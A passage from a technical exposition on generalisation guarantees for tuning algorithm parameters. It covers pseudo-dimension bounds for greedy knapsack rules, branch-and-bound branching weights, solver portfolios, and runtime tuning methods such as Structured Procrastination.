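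This method always finds the highest average on the sample, unlike the local and random searches that people use for solvers, but it doesn't reduce the risk of choosing the wrong ρ. On the sample of nine X and one Y, an exact search selects a value above 0.737, whereas an incomplete search might miss that interval and choose the better rule by accident. All values of ρ in the interval with the highest average tie on the training instances. They may perform differently on new instances, but the guarantee holds for any of them.

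### Adaptive rules, local search and several parameters

The independent-set rule has an *adaptive* version, which Gupta and Roughgarden call superior. After choosing a vertex, it deletes that vertex and its neighbours from the graph, then recalculates the remaining vertices' scores from their new neighbour counts. A vertex's neighbour count can take up to n different values during a run, so β = n. The pseudo-dimension is still O(log n), and the inequality gives an upper bound of 36 for graphs with 100 vertices. The exact search becomes much slower, because a single graph can have up to about 50 million breakpoints instead of 4,950.

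The argument also applies to local search, such as the delivery firm's swapping heuristic. Suppose each step scores every possible change involving at most k objects and makes the highest-scoring one. Then κ and β refer to sets of k objects, and the pseudo-dimension is O(k · log(κβn)). In one of Gupta and Roughgarden's examples, a rule for independent sets removes two vertices and adds two others at each step. This rule has k = 4, κ = 3 and β = n⁴, and for 100 vertices the same count gives a pseudo-dimension of at most 121. If β is hard to determine, limiting the search to T steps ensures that β is at most T.

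With several parameters, the breakpoints become boundaries that divide the parameter space into regions. Taking logarithms turns the knapsack score into ln v − ρ · ln s, and the firm could subtract further terms, such as one for a parcel's weight, each with its own parameter. Every comparison between two items then defines a flat boundary. Counting the regions shows that the pseudo-dimension is at most 89 for five parameters and 100 items, compared with at most 16 for one parameter. But 25 training instances can produce up to about 2 × 10²³ regions, far too many to try one by one. For rules of this kind, extra parameters therefore increase the computing time needed much more than the amount of data needed.

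Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner (2022) give a more general result in *Generalization Bounds for Data-Driven Numerical Linear Algebra*. Suppose that, on any instance, a procedure that uses only arithmetic and if-then tests can decide whether a configuration's loss exceeds a given threshold. With p parameters, the pseudo-dimension is O(p · log(Δq)), where q is the number of different expressions tested and Δ is their highest degree as ratios of polynomials. *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) uses the same framework.

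A method with thousands of parameters can need thousands of instances. Bartlett and colleagues study a method that approximates large matrices using a smaller matrix, whose non-zero entries it learns from examples. They prove that, for small enough errors, any way of learning these entries needs a number of examples at least proportional to the number of entries.

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*, consider an even richer family. Their search program finds shortest paths using an estimate of the remaining distance from each state, and they treat each estimate as a parameter. For n states and equally costly moves, the pseudo-dimension is O(n log n). A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, so this bound is too large to be useful in practice. If the estimate depends only on the eight corner pieces, there are about 88 million different estimates to learn,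 and the bound falls to that number times log n.

### How large the required sample is

The theorem gives the rate at which the required sample grows, but Gupta and Roughgarden leave the constant c unspecified, so a user can't put d = 16 into the formula and get a number of instances. Textbook versions of the theorem also differ. The one that Futuhi and Sturtevant use multiplies the pseudo-dimension by an additional factor of log(H/ε).

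*Refined bounds for algorithm configuration* (2020) uses a bound with explicit constants. It measures the richness of a family by its *Rademacher complexity*, which is roughly how closely the results of some configuration can follow a series of random plus and minus signs. If M is the largest number of intervals that m instances can produce, a standard lemma limits this complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every ρ is then at most

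H · [√(2 · ln M/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))].

For knapsack, M = m · n(n − 1)/2 + 1. With H = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, about 22,000 instances are enough for 100 items, and about 27,000 for 1,000 items. The number of items has little effect because the sample size depends on it only logarithmically. The delivery firm would still need more than 70 years to collect either sample.

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require only 2,956 instances for a fixed list of 65,536 configurations. This argument doesn't apply directly to the intervals, because their breakpoints depend on the sample. The proof also has to account for the breakpoints that new instances would add, which makes the bound looser.

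Like the finite-class bound, these numbers hold even for the worst possible distribution. In the example with X and Y, just ten instances lead to the right choice 99% of the time, because the two good candidates differ by 3.5 in expected value. The theorem is more useful for showing which changes to a family greatly increase the number of instances needed than for deciding how many to collect.

The factor H² can also greatly increase the number of instances needed. Only the ratio H/ε matters, so an error of 1% of the maximum gives the same factor of 10,000 whether the values are in cents or in millions. But H must be at least as large as the value of the most valuable instance that can occur. If the firm occasionally loads a lorry with parcels worth 100 times as much as a van's, H is 100 times as large, and the same absolute error requires 10,000 times as many instances. The firm could instead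 divide each result by an upper limit on what that load could earn, which reduces H to 1. It would then maximise the average share of the possible income, and the best ρ for that may not be the best for total income.

### Instances without a fixed distribution

Gupta and Roughgarden use their results to interpret the 2016 auction in which the US communications regulator bought back broadcasting licences. A greedy rule determined the order in which television stations left the auction and kept their licences. Much like the independent-set rule, it favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered with many others. Its designers chose the exact formula by trial and error on synthetic instances that they considered representative. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that the small pseudo-dimension of such rules justifies this approach after the fact. This justification covers only sampling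 error, since the theorem does not guarantee that the synthetic instances resembled the actual auction.

The theorem also fails if the instances arrive in an unfavourable order and are not drawn from a fixed distribution. Cohen-Addad and Kanade (2016), in *Online Optimization of Smoothed Piecewise Constant Functions*, give an example in which a tuner must choose a parameter value between 0 and 1 before seeing each instance. On every instance, the values in one interval of length 1/5 score 1 and all others score 0. An opponent looks at the values that have scored 1 on every instance so far and tosses a coin to decide whether the next interval will contain the left or the right half of them. From the second instance on, no tuner has an expected score above 1/2 per instance, yet some fixed value scores 1 every time. Each instance has only three constant pieces, so the pseudo-dimension is small.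 Gupta and Roughgarden prove a similar result for the independent-set rule, using actual graphs.

This example requires an opponent who can place the breakpoints with unlimited precision. Cohen-Addad and Kanade show that a little randomness in the breakpoints' positions rules it out. The total shortfall after T instances, compared with the best fixed value, then grows only like √(T log T), so the average shortfall per instance goes to zero. *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (2017) proves a bound of order H · n² · √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for the knapsack rule when the item values are sufficiently random. This shows that learning is possible but not that it is fast, because for 100 items the bound falls below the trivial limit of H · T only after about 100 million instances.

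### Estimation error and the limits of the family

All these guarantees compare the chosen ρ with the best ρ, which may be poor. The shortfall from the true optimum is the excess risk, which comes from choosing ρ on a sample, plus the difference in value between the optimum and the best rule in the family. Gupta and Roughgarden call this difference *representation error*. The best solutions for X and Y are worth 11 and 10, an average of 10.5, while the best ρ averages 10. A firm that chooses a large ρ by mistake averages 6.5, which is 4 below the optimum. More training instances can recover 3.5 of that, but the remaining 0.5 is representation error.

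A small pseudo-dimension is therefore not evidence that a family's rules perform well. A family that consists of one bad rule has zero excess risk, and a modest sample is enough to estimate accurately how badly that rule performs.

The firm could reduce the representation error by enlarging the family, for example by running the greedy rule with two values of ρ on every instance and keeping the better solution. With ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, this earns the full 10.5 on X and Y. It also guarantees at least half of the optimal value on any instance whose items each fit in the knapsack on their own. Ranking only by value per unit of size has no such guarantee, since it earns just a fifth of the optimum on Y. Gupta and Roughgarden show that running q rules from the family and keeping the best solution raises the pseudo-dimension to O(q · log(κβn)). For two rules and 100 items, the limit rises from 16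 to 34, which is a small increase given the guarantee.

Another way is to let ρ depend on a feature of the instance. If the feature has F possible values and the original family has pseudo-dimension d, the new family has pseudo-dimension at most F · d. On X and Y, the firm could choose ρ from the number of items alone.

A family can be rich enough to come close to the optimum and still have a manageable pseudo-dimension. Gupta and Roughgarden give an example by reinterpreting earlier work on sorting n numbers. The algorithms distribute the numbers into buckets, whose boundaries are learned from past inputs, and then sort each bucket. The pseudo-dimension of this family is O(n^(1+c)), where c is a small positive constant that the designer chooses. If the n numbers are independent, some algorithm in the family takes at most a constant factor longer than the best possible one. If they are correlated,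 the bound on the pseudo-dimension still holds, but even the best algorithm in the family may be far slower than the optimum.

The firm can estimate its representation error without solving any knapsack problem exactly. If it could pack fractions of parcels, the best plan would be to load them in order of value per unit of size and cut the last one to fit. The value of this plan is an upper limit on what any real packing can earn. For both X and Y, the limit is 11. If the tuned rule averages 10 on new instances, a better ρ and a better family together could add at most 10%.

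## Branching parameters and solver portfolios in integer programming

A greedy rule ranks the items and packs them, so its breakpoints are few and easy to find. An integer-programming solver may make thousands of decisions on a single instance, and each one affects later decisions, so a small change in a parameter can change the whole search. Counting intervals still gives guarantees for such solvers, but these guarantees require far more training instances.

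### How a solver chooses where to branch

CPLEX and SCIP are built around *branch and bound*. Suppose every variable must be 0 or 1 and the goal is to maximise a linear function. The solver first allows fractions, which gives an easier problem called the *relaxation*. The relaxation's optimal value is an upper limit on the value of any whole-number solution. If a variable is fractional in the relaxation's solution, the solver can *branch* on it by creating two subproblems, one with the variable fixed at 0 and the other at 1. Repeating this produces a tree of subproblems, or nodes. The solver closes a node if its relaxation has no solution, has a whole-number solution, or cannot beat the best solution found so far.

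In *Learning to Branch*, Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018) illustrate branch and bound with a knapsack of capacity 100 and seven items. The relaxation packs two whole items and half of a third item, which gives an upper bound of 140. Leaving the third item out lowers the bound to 135, and packing it whole lowers the bound to 136. After a few more branches, the solver finds a solution worth 133 and stops, because no open node can lead to a better one.

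When several variables are fractional, the choice between them strongly affects the size of the tree. A common rule looks at how far the limit drops in each of the two subproblems, and gives the variable the score

μ · (smaller drop) + (1 − μ) · (larger drop).

The solver branches on the variable with the highest score. The weight μ lies between 0 and 1, and researchers have recommended 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. SCIP used 5/6, which had done best in a comparison with 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.

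Suppose variable A has drops of 0.5 and 0.5, and variable B has drops of 0.125 and 0.75. A's score is always 0.5, while B's is 0.75 − 0.625μ. The solver branches on B if μ is below 0.4 and on A if it is above. A configuration is a value of μ, and the loss is the number of nodes in the finished tree, up to a limit C at which the solver stops.

### From dual functions to pseudo-dimension

In *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, Balcan, DeBlasio and colleagues (2021) give a general way to analyse such parameters. They fix an instance and call the loss, as a function of the parameters, the *dual function* of that instance. For the knapsack instance Y in the previous section, the dual function is 10 for ρ below 0.699 and 2 above it. The dual functions of the branching rule are also piecewise constant, because the outcome of each comparison between two scores changes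 at most once as μ increases, and values of μ that lead to the same decisions produce the same tree.

Their theorem applies when every dual function has at most k boundaries that divide the parameter space into regions, and the loss follows a simple formula within each region. The bound depends on k and two other quantities:

- V is the largest number of boundaries for which some parameter setting lies on every possible combination of sides.
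- P is the largest number of formulas, each with its own threshold, for which the parameter settings produce every combination of high and low values.

The pseudo-dimension is then

O((P + V) · ln(P + V) + V · ln k).

The proof extends the interval count for greedy rules. N instances have at most kN boundaries in total, which create at most (ekN)^V regions, where e is about 2.718. Within each region, the formulas can produce at most (eN)^P patterns of high and low results. If the family shatters the N instances, then 2^N ≤ (ekN)^V · (eN)^P, which fails once N is large enough.

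With a single parameter, V is 1, because no value can be both below the lower of two breakpoints and above the higher one. If the pieces are also constant, P is 0 and the pseudo-dimension grows only with ln k. With p parameters, flat boundaries, and linear or constant pieces, the pseudo-dimension is O(p · ln(pk)).

The shape of the boundaries can matter more than their number. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* describes a family of voting rules for n people in which every dual function has only two boundaries, yet the pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to n. The rules have a weight for each voter, so V is n. In another example, a family of methods for aligning biological sequences has up to n breakpoints per instance, and its pseudo-dimension grows at least as fast as log n. These examples show that the theorem cannot be improved by more than logarithmic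 factors in general.

For the branching weight, *Learning to Branch* had already derived a bound in 2018 by counting the breakpoints directly, one level of the tree at a time. At the root, each of the n variables has a score that is a straight line in μ. The highest of n lines changes at most n − 1 times, so there are at most n intervals with a fixed first choice. Within each interval, the two nodes on the next level can each divide it again into at most n parts. Level i has at most 2^(i−1) nodes, so it multiplies the number of intervals by at most 2^(i−1) · n. After n levels, the total is at most

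2^(n(n−1)/2) · nⁿ.

For 100 variables, this number has 1,691 digits. The bound on the pseudo-dimension depends on the number's logarithm, so the pseudo-dimension is O(n²), which also follows from the later general theorem. The calculation used for the greedy rules gives an upper bound of 5,626, compared with 16 for the knapsack rule with 100 items. Since the required sample grows roughly in proportion to the pseudo-dimension, tuning μ could need about 350 times as many instances for the same relative precision.

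This count applies when the scores at a node depend only on the path from the root to that node. Some popular rules also use averages of the drops observed elsewhere in the tree. For these rules, *Learning to Branch* bounds the number of intervals by n^(2(C+1)), where C is the maximum tree size allowed. With 100 variables and C = 10,000, the pseudo-dimension could be as high as about 133,000.

### Why a fixed grid can miss every good weight

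*Learning to Branch* proves that any fixed list of values of μ can miss every good one. This is a drawback of testing such a list to avoid an infinite family, an option the tuner also has with the greedy rules.

The construction starts from an equation with no whole-number solution, such as 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) = 5. The left side is even for any choice of 0s and 1s, and the right side is odd. Branch and bound doesn't use this parity argument, so it has to search a tree that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each instance combines one such equation in n − 3 variables with another in just 3. The solver can stop as soon as it has ruled out either equation. The tree stays small if the solver starts with the short equation, but if it starts with the long one, it keeps branching on those variables and builds a tree of 2^((n−4)/2) nodes, or 262,144 for n = 40.

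The value of μ determines whether the solver branches first on variable A or B from the earlier example, where A is from the long equation and B is from the short one. The tree is therefore small when μ is below 0.4 and enormous when it is above 0.4. Adjusting the function to be maximised can move this breakpoint anywhere between 1/3 and 1/2. A second construction gives an enormous tree below the breakpoint and a small one above it.

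Suppose half of all instances are of the first kind, with a breakpoint at 0.41, and half are of the second kind, with a breakpoint at 0.40.

| μ | Tree for a breakpoint at 0.40 | Tree for a breakpoint at 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.40 | enormous | small |
| between 0.40 and 0.41 | small | small |
| above 0.41 | small | enormous |

With 100 variables, the expected tree has at least about 7 million nodes for any μ outside the narrow interval, and only a constant number inside it. All five values in the comparison on which SCIP's setting is based lie outside the interval. A grid with steps of 0.01 also misses it, because no grid value lies strictly between 0.40 and 0.41. Moving the two breakpoints closer together makes a finer grid miss the interval too.

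More training instances would not help a tuner that uses the grid. The average tree sizes on the sample would correctly show that every value on the grid is bad, so the generalisation gap could be small while the excess risk stays enormous. The remedy is to use the training instances to choose which values to test. *Learning to Branch* describes a program that runs the solver on each training instance once for every tree that any μ can produce, and records during each run where the next breakpoint lies. With ten training instances from the example, the program finds the good interval unless all ten are of the same kind, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening.

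The experiments in *Learning to Branch* showed less extreme differences. Balcan and colleagues used CPLEX with its cutting planes, heuristics and initial simplification turned off. They measured average tree sizes on 100 instances from each of two generators of auction problems, and on 500 instances of each of three other problems: choosing where to build facilities, clustering points, and separating two classes of points with a line. The best μ was close to 1 for one auction generator, the facility problem and the clustering problem. For the other auction generator, a μ close to 1 produced trees three times as large as the best μ did. Balcan and colleagues chose the best μ on the same instances they used to measure its tree size, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. That bias is unlikely to explain a factor of three, since μ is the only parameter and the averages cover 100 instances.

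### Replacing dual functions by simpler ones

The worst-case count of intervals is usually far too high. On the auction instances, which have 200 to 400 variables, the dual functions generally had at most 1,600 pieces, and many neighbouring pieces had nearly the same tree size. *Refined bounds for algorithm configuration* therefore replaces each dual function with a simpler one that has few pieces.

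The replacement works if the two functions are close at every parameter value. Suppose the true loss and the simplified loss differ by at most γ on every instance and for every configuration. Replacing one with the other then changes each configuration's empirical risk and population risk by at most γ each, so its generalisation gap changes by at most 2γ. A generalisation guarantee for the simplified loss therefore also holds for the true loss, with an extra error of 2γ.

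Tuning on a sample can fail even when each instance's loss is close, on average over the parameter values, to a function that is easy to learn. *Refined bounds for algorithm configuration* proves this with a loss that equals (1 + cos(rx))/2 when the parameter r is in a very short interval and 1/2 everywhere else, where x describes the instance. On every instance, this loss differs very little from the constant function 1/2 on average over r, and a constant function is trivial to learn. But for any sample size, there are training instances such that, for every pattern of 0s and 1s, some r in the short interval gives losses close to that pattern. A tuner that minimizes empirical risk will choose an r from that interval, and its loss may be nearly 0 on the whole sample even if its expected loss is about 1/2.

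The same problem arises in the grid example. An approximation that left out the interval between 0.40 and 0.41 would be wrong for only 1% of the values of μ, but those are the only good ones. Since a tuner searches for extreme values, a small average error does not guarantee that it will find a good value.

Using fewer pieces in the simplification reduces the sampling error but increases the approximation error, so the method tries every number of pieces up to 1,600 and uses the number that minimizes their sum. In the experiments, the loss was the tree size divided by the limit C, giving a value between 0 and 1. The guarantees had to hold with 99% probability for all values of μ simultaneously. For one auction generator, the earlier bound required 70 million instances to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, while the new one required about 100,000, or 700 times fewer. For the other generator,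 the improvement was 500-fold with the same pair of scoring rules and 250-fold with another pair.

Most of this improvement comes from counting the actual pieces rather than simplifying them. Simplification reduced the required sample by a factor of at most four relative to a bound that used the largest number of pieces observed. The earlier bound was also looser than necessary, because it used the count for arbitrary scoring rules even though the scores here depend only on the node itself. With 400 variables, using the level-by-level count in the same formula would have reduced the 70 million to about 47 million.

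The new bound requires measuring how well simple functions fit the dual functions, which the experiments did by computing the complete dual function of each of 6,000 separate instances. The uncertainty in this measurement adds 0.05 to the bound, so the bound cannot fall below 0.05 however many training instances are used. The old bound is therefore better for samples of about 100 million instances or more.

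### Portfolios and selectors

When two kinds of instance need different values of μ, no single value suits both. Many solvers therefore use a *portfolio*, a small set of configurations, and a *selector* that uses an instance's features to predict which configuration will do best. The delivery firm could keep one configuration for days with many scattered customers and another for days with a few large orders. This takes only one run per instance, unlike running every configuration and keeping the best result, but the selector can pick the wrong configuration.

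Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, analyse the choice of the portfolio and the training of the selector together. They identify three sources of the generalisation gap:

- the number of configurations in the portfolio, q;
- the richness of the family of selectors, which they measure by a number d;
- the complexity of the solver's performance, measured by the largest number of pieces t in any dual function.

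The number d is the *Natarajan dimension*, which extends the idea of shattering to choices among more than two options. It is the largest number of instances for which one can name two different configurations per instance so that the selectors in the family make every possible combination of these choices. For a solver with one parameter, N training instances and losses between 0 and H, the gap is at most of the order

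H · √((d + q · log t)/N),

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the failure probability.

The first part covers mistakes in assigning instances to configurations. The second covers the choice of the configurations themselves, and it remains even if the assignment is fixed in advance. Suppose the firm divides its days into five types by a fixed rule and tunes a separate configuration for each type. It then has only about five of its 25 days to tune each configuration.

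Balcan and colleagues prove that a large portfolio can't avoid this problem in general. In their example, every instance is a number z between 0 and 1, and configuration ρ succeeds if z ≤ ρ. They divide the range into q equal parts and give each part one configuration, either its upper end or its midpoint. On an instance at the upper end of its part, the first choice succeeds and the second fails. With one such instance in each part, the portfolios can produce all 2^q patterns of success and failure, so the pseudo-dimension is at least q. Yet d is zero, because the selector always divides the instances the same way.

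For selectors used in practice, the Natarajan dimension d can be much larger than q. With f features, d is of order f · q for selectors that predict each configuration's performance by a weighted sum of the features, and of order l · q · log(l · q · f) for decision trees with at most l leaves. With 140 features, ten configurations and 1,600 pieces, f · q is 1,400, while q · log₂ t is only about 106. The bound leaves out constants, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that such a firm should worry more about the selector than about the solver's parameters.

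The gap is only part of the total shortfall. The selector may also choose poorly on the training instances, and the portfolio may not be the best one of its size. The full guarantee of Balcan and colleagues includes both losses. The firm can measure the first by comparing the selector's choice on each training instance with the best configuration in the portfolio for that instance. To limit the second, it can build the portfolio greedily, always adding the configuration that most improves the average result when each instance is solved with the best configuration in the portfolio. If the goal is to maximise a score, the greedy portfolio achieves at least 63% of the average score of the best portfolio of the same size on the training instances.

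### Overfitting with a larger portfolio

Balcan and colleagues studied how these errors trade off in practice, using an equal mix of instances from the two auction generators. They tuned CPLEX's branching weight μ, this time with the solver's other techniques turned on. Using 1,000 instances, they built a portfolio of μ values greedily, starting with the best single value. For each value in the portfolio, they trained a *regression forest*, an average of many decision trees, to predict the size of the search tree from 140 features. The selector picked the value with the smallest predicted tree, and they tested it on 10,000 new instances.

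With 200,000 training instances for the selector, test results kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten configurations, although the gap between training and test results also grew. Balcan and colleagues tried portfolios of up to 20 configurations with 100 or 1,000 training instances. Beyond a certain size, adding configurations made test results worse.

This resembles overtuning, but the experiment tests only part of the theory. It varied the size of the selector's training set but always built the portfolio from 1,000 instances. The decline therefore shows that the selector's mistakes hurt performance more as its options increased, and it provides little evidence about errors in choosing the portfolio.

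Selection errors can easily cancel the gain from adding a configuration to a portfolio. Suppose a new configuration halves the tree on 5% of instances and doubles it on all others, and the trees are otherwise equally large. A perfect selector would use it only on the 5% and reduce the average tree by 2.5%. If the selector also picks it on 2.6% of the other instances, almost the whole gain is lost. Later additions to a greedy portfolio usually help fewer instances than earlier ones, so they need an increasingly accurate selector. Choosing the configuration with the smallest predicted tree leads to the winner's curse again, because a configuration is more likely to be chosen when the selector underestimates its tree.

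The firm can find a suitable size by testing portfolios of one, two, three and more configurations on separate validation days and stopping when the results no longer improve.

### Several parameters and learned policies

Besides choosing a variable, solvers decide which open node to explore next and which *cutting planes* to add. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number solution. SCIP, for example, scores each candidate cut by a weighted sum of four features, including how far the current fractional solution violates the cut and what share of the cut's variables must be whole numbers.

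*Sample Complexity of Tree Search Configuration* (2021) covers all three decisions together when each score is a weighted sum. In this case, flat boundaries divide the space of weights into regions, and all settings in the same region lead the solver through the same sequence of actions. Cheng and Basu (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, slightly improve the bound. For W weights in total and at most r rounds, they show that the pseudo-dimension is

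O(W · r · (log a₁ + log a₂ + log a₃)),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the largest numbers of nodes, cuts and variables to choose from at any step. The 2021 bound had an additional term, W · log W. For 20 weights, 1,000 rounds and choices among 1,000 nodes, 1,100 cuts and 100 variables, the main term is about 534,000 before constants, and the term they removed is about 86. The improvement is therefore of little practical importance.

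The more important result concerns neural networks, which many recent solvers use to score nodes, cuts or variables. The score is then no longer a linear function of the weights, but for common types of network, the space of weights still divides into regions in which every score is a polynomial. Within a region, two scores are equal along a curved boundary. Between these boundaries the solver takes the same actions, so the tree size is again piecewise constant. Compared with the bound for weighted sums, the bound for neural networks multiplies the number of weights in each network by its number of hidden layers and adds a small term for the number of neurons.

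These bounds are so large mainly because of the number of rounds. Cheng and Basu therefore also consider a network that only selects cuts at the root, before any branching, while fixed rules make the other decisions. Suppose a network with two hidden layers and 1,000 weights picks up to 10 cuts in each of 5 rounds, from at most 1,000 candidates. Ignoring constants, its bound is about 1,300 times smaller than the bound for three such networks that make all decisions over 10,000 rounds, on problems with 400 variables and 500 constraints. A firm with few training instances therefore has good reason to let a network make a few early decisions instead of all of them.

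These guarantees limit the generalisation gap however the network is trained, but they don't ensure that the network is close to the best available. Developers often train such networks to imitate a slow, high-quality rule instead of minimising tree size directly. The resulting network's empirical risk may be much higher than the lowest achievable, so its excess risk can be large even if its generalisation gap is small. Cheng and Basu list the effect of the choice of expert, the rule being imitated, as an open question. In their application, the loss is also the number of nodes, so a network that shrinks the tree but takes longer at each node could still slow the solver down.

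Recent work also shows how far bounds for several parameters can be improved. *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* studies a setting outside integer programming, where the loss comes from fitting a model with h hyperparameters and v internal parameters. An instance here is a whole dataset, not a single example. Suppose the fitted model's training loss is the quantity of interest, and for each dataset it is a piecewise polynomial function of all h + v parameters, with M boundaries, T pieces and degree at most Δ. The pseudo-dimension is then at most of the order

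h · log T + h · v · log(M + v) + h · v · log Δ.

An earlier bound had h² instead of h in the term for the degree, where h is the number of hyperparameters. With ten hyperparameters, that term is a tenth as large in the new bound.

The 2026 paper also shows that the bound cannot be improved much in general. It constructs losses whose pseudo-dimension grows at least as fast as h · log T, and others whose pseudo-dimension grows at least as fast as h · v · log(1 + M/v). An earlier result had already established growth of at least h · v · log Δ for some losses. Each construction shows that a different part of the bound is necessary, and only the term for the number of boundaries might still be reduced slightly. Because these losses were specially constructed, an ordinary problem may need far fewer datasets.

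The paper proves a weaker upper bound for the more common case, where the model is fitted in training and evaluated with a separate validation loss. The bound's main term grows with h · v², and the matching lower bounds do not cover this case. For a model with 1,000 internal parameters, v² is a million, so this guarantee is unlikely to help a user who has a few dozen datasets.

### Bounds and experiments compared

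For the first auction generator, the following sample sizes guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 99% probability. The last size comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Basis of the guarantee | Values of μ covered | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| worst-case number of pieces | all | 70,000,000 |
| simplified dual functions | all | about 100,000 |
| average on separate test instances | the chosen one | 265 |

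The error of 0.1 is a fraction of the tree limit C. C must have been roughly 7,000 nodes to produce the figure of 70 million, so the guarantee allows an error of about 700 nodes and an excess risk of up to 1,400. If most trees have fewer than 1,400 nodes, even 100,000 instances don't guarantee a useful choice of μ.

Experiments with a single configuration suggest that much smaller samples are enough. *Learning to Branch* reports a threefold difference between values of μ in averages over 100 instances. Hutter and colleagues found good CPLEX configurations for auction problems with only ten training instances, but 70 were too few for the more varied ORLIB set. Both results are consistent with the bounds, which must also hold for distributions like the one with breakpoints at 0.40 and 0.41.

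Adding configurations to a portfolio eventually made the results worse, even with 1,000 training instances. A firm with a few hundred instances should therefore start with one well-tested configuration and add a second only if it clearly helps on separate instances.

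## Runtime tuning when rare instances take very long

The guarantees so far all depend on H, the largest loss a run can have. Without a captime, runtime has no upper limit, and a few very slow instances can dominate the mean. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Computational Resources*, illustrate this with two configurations. Configuration A solves every instance in 2 seconds, so its population risk is 2 seconds. Configuration B takes 1 second on most instances but never finishes on a fraction δ of them, so its population risk is infinite.

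Suppose δ is 0.001. A sample of 100 instances then has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, B averages 1 second on the sample, and a tuner that minimises empirical risk chooses B. The sample would need about 2,995 instances to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

### Why no sample size is always enough

A tuner can't solve this problem by fixing a large sample size in advance, because the failures may be rarer still. If the tuner uses m instances and B fails on a fraction 0.05/m of all instances, the sample contains no failure at least 95% of the time. B's results are then identical to those of a configuration that always takes 1 second. No rule based on these results can avoid both choosing B when it sometimes fails, which makes the excess risk infinite, and choosing A when B never fails, which doubles the necessary runtime.

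This can happen even when every runtime is finite. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2018), in *LeapsAndBounds*, consider a configuration that takes b seconds with probability 1/b and no time otherwise. Its mean runtime is 1 second for any b, but if b is a million, 100 test runs will almost certainly all take no time. Runtime distributions with rare but extremely long runs are called *heavy-tailed* and are common in practice.

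A captime makes H finite, but which configuration is better can then depend on the captime. If a failed run is counted as taking the captime, B has a lower expected loss than A when the captime is below 1,001 seconds and a higher one when it is above. A long captime also makes tuning slow. Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier (2017), in *Efficiency Through Procrastination*, point out that the worst-case time needed to find a configuration with a nearly optimal mean runtime grows in proportion to the captime, even if the best configuration is always fast.

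### Near-optimality with a failure fraction

Kleinberg and his co-authors therefore relax the goal and let the chosen configuration fail on a small fraction of instances. In this section, δ is that fraction, and ζ is the probability that the guarantee is wrong, which earlier sections called δ. Let OPT be the lowest mean runtime of any configuration. A configuration is *(ε, δ)-optimal* if there is a time limit τ such that

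- its mean runtime is at most (1 + ε) · OPT when every run stops at τ and counts as τ if unfinished;
- it needs longer than τ on at most a fraction δ of instances.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with three configurations and 1,000 equally likely instances.

| Configuration | Runtimes | Mean | Near-optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10 ms on all instances | 10 ms | ε = 0, δ = 0 |
| C2 | 11 ms on 990, 1,000 ms on 10 | 20.89 ms | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 |
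| C3 | 5 ms on 800, 100 ms on 100, 1,000 ms on 100 | 114 ms | ε = 0, δ = 0.2 |

C3 has by far the worst mean runtime, but it is the fastest choice for a user who can leave a fifth of the instances unsolved.

This definition has a weakness, which Weisz and colleagues acknowledge. If every configuration fails on some hopeless instances, OPT is infinite and every configuration counts as near-optimal. Later work therefore applies a limit to both sides of the comparison. Let R^δ(i) be the mean runtime of configuration i when its time limit is just long enough for all but a fraction δ of instances. The chosen configuration c must satisfy

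R^δ(c) ≤ (1 + ε) · min R^(δ/2)(i),

where the minimum covers all configurations i. For configurations A and B, with ε below 1, this gives the following results.

| Accepted failure fraction δ | R^δ of B | Lowest R^(δ/2) | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 s | 1 s | B |
| 0.0015 | 1 s | 2 s (A) | A and B |
| 0.0005 | infinite | 2 s (A) | A |

The right side uses δ/2 because no finite sample is enough to verify the condition with δ on both sides. R^δ can be tiny for a configuration that fails on slightly less than a fraction δ of instances and enormous for one that fails on slightly more, and a sample can't reliably distinguish the two. With δ/2, the chosen configuration is compared only with configurations that stay clearly within the accepted fraction.

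The condition limits the mean runtime only if the user stops the slow runs. A user of B could stop any run that has not finished after 1 second and switch to A. This would solve every instance, in 1.002 seconds on average, which is faster than A alone.

### Structured Procrastination

A tuner that measures runtimes also spends that time itself. ParamILS, irace and similar programs stop a run either at a fixed maximum or at a limit based on a run they have already finished. They may therefore have to sit through a very long run of a bad configuration before they have any basis for a shorter limit. *Structured Procrastination*, the method in *Efficiency Through Procrastination*, avoids this by starting with very short limits:

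1. It gives every configuration the same random sequence of instances, each with a random seed. The first of these form a queue, with a time limit of, say, 1 millisecond per run.
2. It averages the times recorded for each configuration, counting a stopped run as its time limit, and picks the configuration with the lowest average. A configuration without any runs counts as zero.
3. It takes the first instance from that configuration's queue and runs it up to the limit.
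4. If the run finishes, it records the time and adds a new instance to the queue when needed. If the run doesn't finish, it doubles the limit and moves the instance to the back of the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user stops it. It then returns the configuration with the most total running time, along with the failure fraction δ that the results support.

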